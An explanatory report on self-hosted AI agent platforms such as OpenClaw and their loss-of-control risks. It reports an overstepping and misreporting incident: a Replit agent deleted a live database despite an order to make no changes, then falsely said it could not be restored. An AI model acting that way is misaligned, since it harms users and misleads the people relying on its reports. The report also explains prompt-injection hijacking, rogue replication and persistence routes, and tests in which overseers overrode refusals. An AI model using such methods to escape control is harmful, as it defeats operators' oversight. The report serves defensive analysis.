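# Amateur-built AI agent platforms and the risk of losing control

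## How a self-hosted agent works and what loss of control means

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it act (send an email, run a command, move money) as well as write text. A self-hosted agent platform is software that a person installs on their own computer or a rented server to run such an agent, often day and night. The best known is OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025 and within months had one of the largest followings of any project on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), traces it to a hobbyist's "vibe-coding" project, in which an AI model writes much of the code, and notes that it was released without extensive security testing.

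Rules about AI escaping human control have mostly been aimed at the companies that develop models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models both mention loss of control and place duties on these companies. The most prominent of them are the frontier laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Someone who installs an agent on a spare laptop is not developing a model. Could a platform that nobody reviewed for security let AI escape human control, even if every frontier laboratory behaved well?

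### One email, part by part

Suppose a landlord runs OpenClaw on an old laptop. She has connected it to her email, calendar and WhatsApp, and told it to answer her tenants' routine questions. She is the operator, the person who set the agent up and has the authority to change or stop it. A tenant writes to ask when someone will service the boiler.

The question arrives through a messaging channel, in this case the landlord's ordinary mail account. To read and answer mail, the platform needs a key (also called a token or credential), a secret string that lets whoever holds it use an account or service. OpenClaw stores most of these keys on the machine it runs on, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may contain secrets. The landlord can cut the agent off at this point by withdrawing the key in her mail settings, and the mail company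 can also withdraw it.

The next component is the gateway, a program that runs all the time and handles every messaging connection on the machine, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. It routes messages and checks who may talk to the agent. On a normal installation it now accepts connections only from the laptop itself, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message on. OpenClaw's *Security* lists exceptions, including the prepackaged "container" version, which listens for outside connections by default. A stranger who obtained the gateway's own token and could reach the gateway could give the agent orders.

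The gateway is also the main off switch. An operator who suspects a break-in should first stop the gateway process, then close outside access, then replace the keys, following the order in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*. If OpenClaw is running under a supervising program that restarts the gateway whenever it stops, the operator has to stop that program as well.

The gateway passes the email to the runtime, which runs the agent's working loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens there. The runtime collects the agent's standing instructions, the relevant memories, descriptions of the available tools and the recent conversation, adds the new message, and sends all of it to a model. The model usually belongs to a provider, a company that runs it on its own computers and answers over the internet, and the landlord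 pays for each call through another key. IMDA warns that emails and files the agent can open may be sent to the provider along with the question without the user knowing. The provider can refuse the request or cancel the key. A frontier laboratory is necessarily involved only at this step, and only if the landlord chose one of its models.

The model only produces text. To use a tool, such as a calendar search, it writes a request in an agreed format. The runtime reads the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the boiler example, one turn of the loop finds the date and another sends the reply.

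The agent's tools can reach much more than a calendar. By default, the agent has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so it can open any file the landlord can, including those where OpenClaw keeps its keys. Operators can move keys into a protected store, but this is optional and decided key by key. Commands also run without anyone's approval by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this default as deliberate, on the assumption that there is a single trusted operator. The landlord can turn approvals on, or confine the tools to a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine. If she does neither, an action that has started will stop only when she ends the process or when the outside service, such as the calendar company or the bank, refuses it.

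After replying, the agent may write itself a note that the tenant prefers morning visits. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, notes are kept in `MEMORY.md` and a dated file of daily notes, next to `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's personality. The landlord can open these files and delete a line. They hold no keys unless someone puts one there, though the stored transcripts of past sessions can contain passwords that people pasted in. The files cannot enforce a rule such as "never send money". The rule works only as long as the model follows it, and text that arrives later can override it.

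If the tenant also wants a receipt, the agent can use a skill the landlord has installed. A skill is an add-on of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, divide a skill into a description that helps the agent find it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting files that can include programs. The model picks the tools each time the skill runs, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. Without a sandbox, a skill's programs can reach whatever the agent can reach, so a skill can do damage without keys of its own. Members of the public write most of the skills on the open marketplaces, and these skills often get little vetting. The landlord can remove a bad skill, but that does not retrieve any data it has already copied.

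The agent can do all of this without an email to trigger it. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to act without being asked. OpenClaw has since made heartbeats part of its general scheduling system, and first-time setup now creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every thirty minutes. Each run can use the access the agent already has. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, deleting the job stops it permanently. If the landlord doesn't delete it, the agent will keep working while she sleeps.

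### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Now suppose the next email appears to be a question about the boiler, but further down it asks the agent for the tenants' bank details. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, which is text placed in something an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. The result is hijacking, where the agent acts for someone other than its operator. The sender did not have to break a password. Restricting who may chat with the agent does not help much, because the hostile text can be in any web page, attachment or email that the agent opens.

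The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A model receives the landlord's orders, the agent's notes and the stranger's email as one long sequence, which it then continues. It has no separate input for commands. A platform can wrap the email in markers that label it as untrusted, as OpenClaw does, but the markers are also text in that sequence. Training makes the model tend to treat the marked text as untrusted, but clever wording can overcome that tendency. Operating systems solved a related problem decades ago by keeping each program's memory separate. Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent separation in OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built with security as its main goal, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

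The tendency has become much stronger. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, which counted an attack as a success only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both. Even a 0.5 percent rate is risky because attackers can send many emails for free. If each of 200 hostile messages independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63 percent of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and the same guide cites published success rates above 80 percent against the best defenses once an attacker adapts to them.

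The OpenClaw developers sensibly recommend that users "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit what a manipulated agent can do. One of their suggestions is to have a second agent with no tools read the mail and pass on a summary. They also close bug reports that show only prompt injection, with no breach of a policy, a login or a sandbox, because they regard the injection itself as a known condition. But limits make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot open the calendar cannot tell the tenant when the boiler service is, and people install these agents for their broad access.

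### Hosted and open-weight models

OpenClaw can call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, and an operator can switch between them. With a hosted model, every request passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect it, refuse it or suspend the operator's account.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without its developer seeing how it is used. Once the files are out, the developer cannot recall them, and a user can remove the model's trained refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and concludes that laboratories' safeguards against misuse of closed models do not work for open-weight ones. A laboratory's precautions therefore protect against a given level of ability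 for perhaps a year, until open-weight models reach it.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can close their accounts. No third party can cut off a small model that runs on the landlord's own laptop, and smaller models are also markedly easier to hijack.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be impossible or "extremely costly". The *Singapore Consensus* similarly refers to advanced systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

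The Safety Report covers only active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the controls on them. The Consensus also covers passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that their own control wears away. It adds that people may release highly autonomous agents on purpose, a route to loss of control that closely fits self-hosted agents, and cites the agent projects Moltbook and Conway as early signs.

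Stix and colleagues placed a dozen published loss-of-control scenarios on two scales, severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The bounded degree deserves the most attention for amateur-built platforms. It overlaps with what the Safety Report calls "extremely costly", and it requires a machine that is very hard to switch off, but not a superhuman one.

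Most of what can go wrong on the landlord's laptop is not loss of control. If a thief copies her keys, that is a data breach. Security officials sometimes call this "loss of control" too, meaning control over personal information, but it can happen without an AI system doing anything, and she can cancel the keys. If a fraudster hijacks her agent to cheat her tenants, that is criminal misuse, and the agent is under the fraudster's control. It would become loss of control only if he too could no longer stop it, or if he left it running where nobody could reach it.

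An accident can do permanent damage without being a loss of control under these definitions. If the agent misreads an instruction and deletes a year of mail, its operator can end the gateway process and restore a backup. Even if she has no backup and the mail is gone for good, she is back in control within a minute. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, similarly distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in a test from a situation in which people cannot reliably correct or shut down a system.

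### The links in a pathway

A breach or a hijacking can still be a step toward loss of control. The Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. For a self-hosted agent, it helps to split these into five narrower conditions, which would all have to hold for the same agent at the same time.

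1. Access to resources. The agent has keys, money or computing power, and permission to use them. An agent with a cloud account can rent new machines, which a customer-service chatbot cannot.
2. Harmful direction. This can come from a hijacker, from a careless instruction that the agent carries too far, or from the model itself, if training left it with tendencies that nobody intended. An operator can also supply it deliberately. The Safety Report mentions people who may want to free AI systems from restrictions on ethical grounds.
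3. Absence of supervision. Nobody is watching when the agent acts, or they notice too late. IMDA advises against leaving an agent alone for long periods, above all one that can run commands or use accounts, and a heartbeat makes being left alone the normal condition.
4. Persistence. The agent carries on after a restart, a cancelled key or the loss of a machine. A mild form is hostile text that has got into the memory files and goes on steering the agent in later sessions. The extreme form is rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and pays for its own running, with nobody in charge.
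5. Failure of shutdown. The operator, the model provider and the companies that host the machine and the accounts all fail to stop the agent. This is why IMDA wants off switches to lie where the agent cannot alter them.

The landlord's laptop has the first link from the day she sets it up, one email can supply the second, and the third is present on most nights. The last two are missing because her agent depends on one provider's model and runs on one machine, which she can switch off. To have them, the agent would need to run somewhere she could not reach, on a model that no provider could withdraw, with some way to pay for itself. The links are not independent, though, because a single stolen cloud key would provide both access and a second machine.

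How far an agent could get through those last two links depends heavily on the model's ability, and judgments about ability quickly go out of date. In August 2026 the *Singapore Consensus* still called current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it took that judgment from the February report, whose evidence came from models that are now well behind the best.

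## Hobby agents, stolen keys and the first replication tests, 2023 to 2025

Hobbyists were running agents well before OpenClaw. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, put a program called Auto-GPT on GitHub on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It soon became the top trending project on the site. Other programmers published similar projects that spring, such as BabyAGI and SuperAGI.

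### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT ran the same kind of loop that OpenClaw runs today, with GPT-4 choosing each step, such as searching the web or saving a file. The user gave the agent a name, a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals. Richards wanted Auto-GPT to pursue long-term goals without constant human help, unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after every answer. Auto-GPT needed a paid OpenAI account, so every working copy held an OpenAI key.

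One user set up a copy of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT, with goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humankind on Twitter, but lacked the ability to get any further. ChaosGPT was a prank, but somebody had still deliberately given an agent a harmful goal within two weeks of Auto-GPT's release, since the story was in the news by April 10.

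Auto-GPT usually stalled on ordinary goals too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task outgrew GPT-4's window, the agent lost track of what it had done and repeated steps, sometimes endlessly. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, blamed the finite window for agents going "off the rails". Mistakes also piled up, because each step built on the model's own earlier output and nobody corrected it. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right and the agent never repairs an error, a fifty-step task succeeds about 8 percent of the time.

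Getting stuck in a loop was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, where a token is about three quarters of a word. At those rates, a step that sent 6,000 tokens and got 500 back cost 21 cents, so a hundred useless steps cost $21.

Reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Will Knight of *Wired* asked Auto-GPT for a public figure's email address, and it could not find the right one. In *Tom's Hardware*, Avram Piltch suggested that it might be too autonomous to be useful, since it never stopped to ask what the user wanted. Hobby agents running on GPT-4 could fairly be called harmless, but only because the model was weak, and an operator can swap in a better model without rebuilding the rest of the agent.

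### The first replication tests

The research group ARC Evals, now called METR, tested the same kind of agent more carefully. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wanted to know how far agents were from "autonomous replication and adaptation". They counted a system as capable of this to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

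- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own model files and software on new machines, and improve them
- notice when a strategy is failing and try another

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a laboratory out of the definition's requirements, because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a model's files were stolen or leaked. For the same reason, the definition suits amateur-built agents rather well, since someone who runs an open-weight model already has the files.

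The group built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The simplest agent could run commands and write down its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to new copies of themselves. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a volunteer student into giving up a university login. All the tasks were meant to be easier than replication, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate, but passing them would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could.

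Human overseers watched each run. They intercepted actions that might affect outsiders, such as the phishing emails, and played the part of the recipient. They also overrode refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, an overseer replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan, which usually got the model going again. The phishing run described in most detail needed ten such overrides, about 6 percent of the agent's actions. The tests therefore measured what the agents could do with their refusals overridden, which is more than a hobbyist would normally have got from the same hosted models.

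Even so, the agents completed the task in only nine of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

Those eight included the tasks closest to replication. One agent asked to install an open-source model on a rented server rented a large machine and copied some relevant code onto it, but got no further. Another rejected the idea because it never considered a smaller server. An agent asked to set up a Bitcoin wallet created the wallet, then got stuck trying to access its own credentials.

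The agent did even worse on a persistence task, which required it to make sure that its own program would restart within five minutes of a crash. It wrote a restart script without finding out where the program was, then tested the script by trying to kill the program. The researchers had put only a dummy on that machine, but if the real program had been running there, the agent would have shut itself down.

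Kinniment and colleagues saw the same weaknesses repeatedly. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of its failed tasks. Agents also made up results, blamed a correct password for an error in their own code, and delegated work to copies of themselves without passing on the login details. In the phishing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions, many of them sensible on their own, but it researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target.

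The researchers concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of replication. They thought it highly unlikely that casual users of those versions of GPT-4 or Claude could come close without being able to retrain the model. But they said their results put no upper limit on the risk from a given model, because somebody could build better software around it or train it further. The finished GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it in between for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for anything like replication. The group also did not think its tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, which it imagined as having about a hundred times the effective computing power.

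METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with a threat model for rogue replication, and the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of replication tests, in April 2025. Both broke replication into parts that evaluators could judge separately. The 2023 scores are now only of historical interest, because the 2026 evidence on replication comes from far stronger models.

### Leaked keys and "LLMjacking"

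Even when an agent stalled after twenty steps, a thief could still use its key. Beginners often paste a key into a program or a settings file and then publish the whole folder on GitHub. GitGuardian, a security company that scans public code for such mistakes, reported in *The State of Secrets Sprawl* that leaks of OpenAI keys rose 1,212-fold during the 2023 boom compared with the previous year. Much of that increase must reflect how few people had an OpenAI key in 2022.

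It is more worrying that people are so slow to cancel leaked keys. GitGuardian tracked about 645,000 secrets of all kinds that still worked when they leaked in 2023, and emailed the person who had published each one. Owners cancelled 2.6 percent within an hour of the email, and more than 90 percent still worked after five days. Many people delete the file and assume this solves the problem, but anyone who has already copied the key can still use it.

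The best yearly count of leaked AI keys comes from GitGuardian (2026), which found 1,275,105 leaked secrets tied to AI services in public GitHub code in 2025. That was 81 percent more than in 2024, which implies about 700,000 that year. The 2025 AI secrets made up between 4 and 5 percent of the 28.6 million secrets of all kinds that the company found that year. It also found that 64 percent of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked in 2026.

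GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Its AI category seems to include more than keys to models, since the company's discussion of it also covers search, voice and database services. The older edition put all secrets leaked in 2023 at 12.8 million, while GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts them at about 18 million, presumably because the company now recognizes more kinds of secrets. Growth rates within one edition are therefore more reliable than comparisons across editions. GitHub counted 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, while GitGuardian counted 21 million in public code that year.

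Part of the growth in leaked keys in 2025 came from tools for building agents. According to GitGuardian, leaks rose by 570 percent for Dify and 500 percent for Coze, two platforms for assembling agents from ready-made parts. The company worried most about Coze's keys, because they often give broad access to a whole account. It also found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The instructions for setting up these connections often include writing the key directly into the file.

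AI-written code may have made this worse. About 3.2 percent of code contributions made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, roughly twice the usual rate. GitGuardian thought people were producing code faster and repeating their old habits faster too, and it did not blame the tool itself. Many developers were also new to GitHub, where 54 percent of those active in 2025 had made their first contribution that year.

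Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described an attack that his team at the security company Sysdig had observed. Thieves took cloud credentials from a badly maintained server and used them to reach a Claude model, apparently to sell access while the account's owner paid the bill. Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking". The thieves' software could check stolen keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

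Brucato estimated that an attack of this kind could cost its victim more than $46,000 a day. Amazon's cloud let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2 in each region. At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, and $46,080 a day across four regions. This is the worst case under those limits, and nobody is known to have received such a bill. With the newer, more expensive Claude 3 Opus, the maximum rose to more than $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

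In the same follow-up, Sysdig reported detecting more than 85,000 requests over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11, 2024. It could read many of the prompts because some thieves had not checked whether the account was keeping logs. About 95 percent were role-play, most of it sexual. One user seemed to be a student in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft restrict their services, who was getting help with a university project about a chatbot.

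Some of the trade was more organized. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people over what it described as a hacking service built on stolen keys to its OpenAI models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected those keys from public websites. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft later alleged that developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam had got around the safeguards, and that the network had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

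In all of these cases people were using the stolen access, and no agent was using it to keep itself running. The trade still matters for loss of control because it weakens one of the obstacles in the 2023 tests. An agent on a stolen key does not need to earn money to pay for its model, and the provider's records point to the victim. The provider can cancel the key as soon as someone notices the bill, but a seller with many keys can switch to another. The resale of model access continued into 2026.

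GitHub now blocks many uploads that contain a recognizable key, which it says has stopped millions of leaks. OpenAI is one of several hundred companies in GitHub's partner program for dealing with leaked keys. Neither measure helps when a thief takes a key from someone's own computer.

### Langflow, Replit and Nx

Three events in 2025 involved the software around the model. Many people run Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, on their own servers. Versions before 1.3.0 had a function that ran code without requiring a login, so anyone who could reach the server over the internet could take control of it. NIST's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the fault as missing authentication. The fault scored 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

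Langflow's developers had released a fix in March 2025. On May 5 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were already using. In June attackers were still taking over Langflow servers and using them to flood other websites with traffic, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025). Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that attempts to exploit the flaw had come from more than 370 internet addresses within a month. Over 1,600 copies of Langflow were visible from the internet, though it was unclear how many were still vulnerable.

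Trend Micro, a security company that analyzed the campaign, advised operators to install version 1.3.0 or later and block public access to Langflow. A company that hosts its own service can fix it for every customer at once, but Langflow's developers could only publish a new version and hope that people would install it. Three months later, some evidently had not. The attackers in this campaign wanted the servers, not the agents on them. A model provider would have had little chance of noticing the break-in, because it did not need to involve a model.

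In a July 2025 accident that involved no attacker, an agent from the startup Replit deleted a customer's live database. The agent writes and runs software for customers on Replit's own servers. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The deleted data included records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

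Lemkin's order to stop was just more text for the model, like a rule in OpenClaw's memory files, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Separating the databases is the better fix because it works even when the model ignores an instruction. Lemkin could stop the agent at any time, so the accident was not a loss of control.

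The attack on Nx a month later most resembles what came after. Nx is a tool that programmers use to build and test software, installed around six million times a week. It is a professional product, and its makers had regular security audits. On August 26, 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows on GitHub, stole the key that Nx used to publish new versions, and released versions containing malware. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the company's own account, that these versions stayed available for four hours. The malware searched each victim's computer for passwords and keys and posted what it found on public GitHub pages.

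GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 infected systems, and about half still worked when it checked. Two days later the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make private code public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed private projects containing another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid. GitHub quickly took down most of the original pages, but that did not cancel the keys on them.

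Nx no longer keeps a permanent publishing key. GitHub and the package registry now verify each release directly, and a person has to approve it with a second login factor. Strumpflohner said the main mistake was letting anyone with access to the project's code publish to all of its users. He also advised developers to think about what they keep on their own machines, which is good advice for anyone whose agent stores its keys in ordinary files.

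The malware also tried to use its victims' own AI tools, such as Claude or Gemini, to help search for sensitive files. About a third of the infected computers had at least one such tool installed. Using them this way was close to hijacking an agent, because the tool already had its owner's permissions and paid account, and the attackers only had to supply the request.

The malware's attempt to use AI tools mostly failed. It targeted a tool on 366 systems, but only 95 of them (26 percent) produced the file it requested. GitGuardian found that some tools explicitly refused because the request looked like an attempt to steal credentials. Others may have failed because they lacked a login or a permission, so refusals probably do not account for all 271 failures. Still, the laboratories' safety training blocked some requests that their customers had not made, on computers that the laboratories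 did not control. That training would have offered much less protection if the tools had been running an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

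## OpenClaw spreads with thousands of copies exposed, winter 2025 to 2026

The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, a lobster-themed pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised a trademark concern, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and then OpenClaw by the end of that week. According to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page of unofficial documentation, scammers took over the project's accounts on X in the roughly ten seconds between Steinberger giving up one name and claiming the next. They promoted a fake cryptocurrency that reached a market value of $16 million before he denied any involvement. Buyers may have lost far less than the $16 million that ClawDocs lists as stolen, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence.

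The software spread quickly in the same week. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, reports that the number of copies visible from the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under seven days. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had over 200,000 stars on GitHub by late February, and ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) put the total at over 390,000 in October. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click, so neither figure measures how many people ran the software.

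In *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (2026), Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, attributed the attention OpenClaw received to "a stream of security oversights in its design". He thought it had little to do with OpenClaw's features, which resembled those of other agent frameworks. That is probably a little unfair to the users, most of whom seem to have wanted an assistant that could do things for them.

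OpenClaw could connect to email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery. Ying and colleagues describe links to more than twenty messaging services, including WhatsApp, Signal, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and a web browser that the agent controls. Companion programs for phones and Macs could give it access to the camera, the screen and the user's location. *Beyond the Hype*, published on February 9 by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard, warned that an intruder who took over a copy would gain all of this access, along with saved passwords and any cryptocurrency wallet open in the browser. It also advised users to ask whether the agent really needed their credit card.

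### Local trust, plain files and permission checks

In early versions of OpenClaw, the gateway accepted connections from the operator's own machine without a login, on the assumption that they came from the operator. This is fairly reasonable on a private laptop, because a program running there can usually read the owner's files anyway. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unofficial review of the code that mostly takes OpenClaw's side, defends the choice as deliberate and points out that connections from elsewhere did need a password or token.

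A local connection is weak evidence of who is behind it. The operator's web browser, which opens pages written by strangers, runs on the same machine, as does any program the operator has set up to forward outside traffic. Both faults described below depended on this.

OpenClaw also kept its keys in unencrypted files. According to ClawDocs, the security company OX Security found that deleting a key through the settings page left a backup copy on the disk. Ying and colleagues add that the agent's notes and records of its reasoning were often unencrypted too, so an attacker could get them by tricking the agent into reading its own memory. Encryption would have helped against someone who copied the files, but much less against someone who controlled the agent, because an agent that runs unattended has to be able to unlock its own keys.

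The third choice was to give the agent its operator's full access to the disk and to build the checks on what it could do into OpenClaw itself. An operating system can confine a program from the outside even if the program is faulty, whereas a check inside the program fails when the program does. Whoever controls the gateway with the operator's authority can generally change the settings as well. ClawBeat attributes much of the trouble that followed to this choice, and OpenClaw 2.0 later moved to stronger isolation.

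The sources disagree about how strict those internal checks were. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* lists human approval of commands as a default safeguard in the February version, but according to OpenClaw's own documentation, commands run without approval by default. Either the default changed or the reviewer misread it.

### CVE-2026-25253 and the reverse-proxy fault

Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst discovered a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker steal the gateway's login token if the operator clicked a malicious link. The attacker then had full control of the agent and could run commands on the machine. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Steinberger's project fixed it in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January, but the update did not cancel tokens already stolen, so SecurityScorecard told users to replace all their tokens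 after installing it.

This flaw also worked against copies that accepted only local connections. Operators who had followed all the advice about staying off the public internet were still vulnerable until the update. Internet scans would not have found their copies, so counts of exposed copies leave out part of the danger.

The reverse-proxy fault was an authentication bypass. A reverse proxy is a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program behind it. Many people put one in front of a home-made service, often to make it safer. With some setups, OpenClaw's gateway treated all requests that came through the proxy as local and required no login. A stranger could then read the operator's files, emails and WhatsApp conversations, copy keys and give the agent orders. ClawDocs classes the bypass as critical. The fix was a code change and a setting in which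 the operator identifies the proxy, so that the gateway no longer treats those requests as local.

It is unclear how many copies had this problem. According to ClawDocs, the software company JFrog found that 93.4 percent of publicly reachable copies had critical authentication bypasses. But when Censys scanned at the end of January, most of the copies it could reach prompted for a token. The two findings are hard to reconcile if they describe the same population. The JFrog percentage may describe a narrower group, such as copies already identified as vulnerable, so it can't safely be multiplied by any of the totals below.

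### Counting the exposed copies

An exposed instance is a running copy that strangers can reach from the internet, even if they can't take it over. Security companies started counting them in the last week of January, and the first counts were small. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, mentions over 1,800 instances leaking keys and other credentials.

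*Moltbot Unmasked*, from another scanning company, Modat, shows how much the count of exposed copies depends on the search method. Between January 26 and 28, Modat found 1,487 machines announcing the software through a system that devices use to find each other on a local network. Only 88 of them, about 6 percent, had a control panel that Modat could open from the internet. When it searched the web for the panels directly, it found 635. A few machines also had whole folders open to the public, containing files that would let a stranger impersonate the agent on Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp.

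Censys found 21,639 instances on January 31 by searching for control panel web pages with "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the title, so it missed any copy that already had the OpenClaw title. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) adds that this kind of scan can miss copies behind tunnels and proxies. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 instances, but over almost two weeks, which would include copies that had since gone offline. SecurityScorecard identified copies mainly by the small claw icon in the browser tab.

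Later counts differed even more. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), a security blog post, reported 63,070 instances, based on a March 31 search with Censys's tool. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) describes a public list that gives the highest figure, 605,904. The newest figure, more than 54,000 exposed control panels, comes from a Censys report that Axios covered in October in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

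| Date (2026) | Who counted | How | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OECD incident database | Summary of news reports | Over 1,800 instances leaking keys or credentials |
| January 26–28 | Modat | Web search for control panels | 635 panels |
| January 31 | Censys | Page titles, older two names only | 21,639 instances |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | Observation over the whole period | More than 30,000 instances |
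| February 9 | SecurityScorecard, first figures | Browser-tab icon | 40,214 instances |
| February 9 | Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, according to ClawDocs | Patterns in the server's responses | 42,665 instances |
| February, after an update | SecurityScorecard | Continuous scanning | 42,900 unique addresses |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Patterns in the server's responses | 63,070 instances |
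| By June | fanweixiao | Public list of reachable copies | 605,904 instances |
| October | Censys, according to Sabin | Internet-wide scanning | More than 54,000 control panels |

The figure of 605,904 is about eleven times the October figure, and the page that reports it also advertises a commercial product for securing agents. If the list kept the addresses of copies that had since closed, it could grow that large without so many ever being online at once. The Censys figures are a better guide, and they suggest that tens of thousands of copies were still exposed in the second half of the year, well after the press had lost interest.

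Many other AI products were also exposed. Censys found nearly 268,000 reachable systems running 44 AI-related products in July, up from about 164,000 the previous October. The most common was n8n, a work automation tool that can connect agents to other services, with nearly 114,000 systems. Roughly 77,000 of those ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw.

### From 40,214 instances to confirmed takeovers

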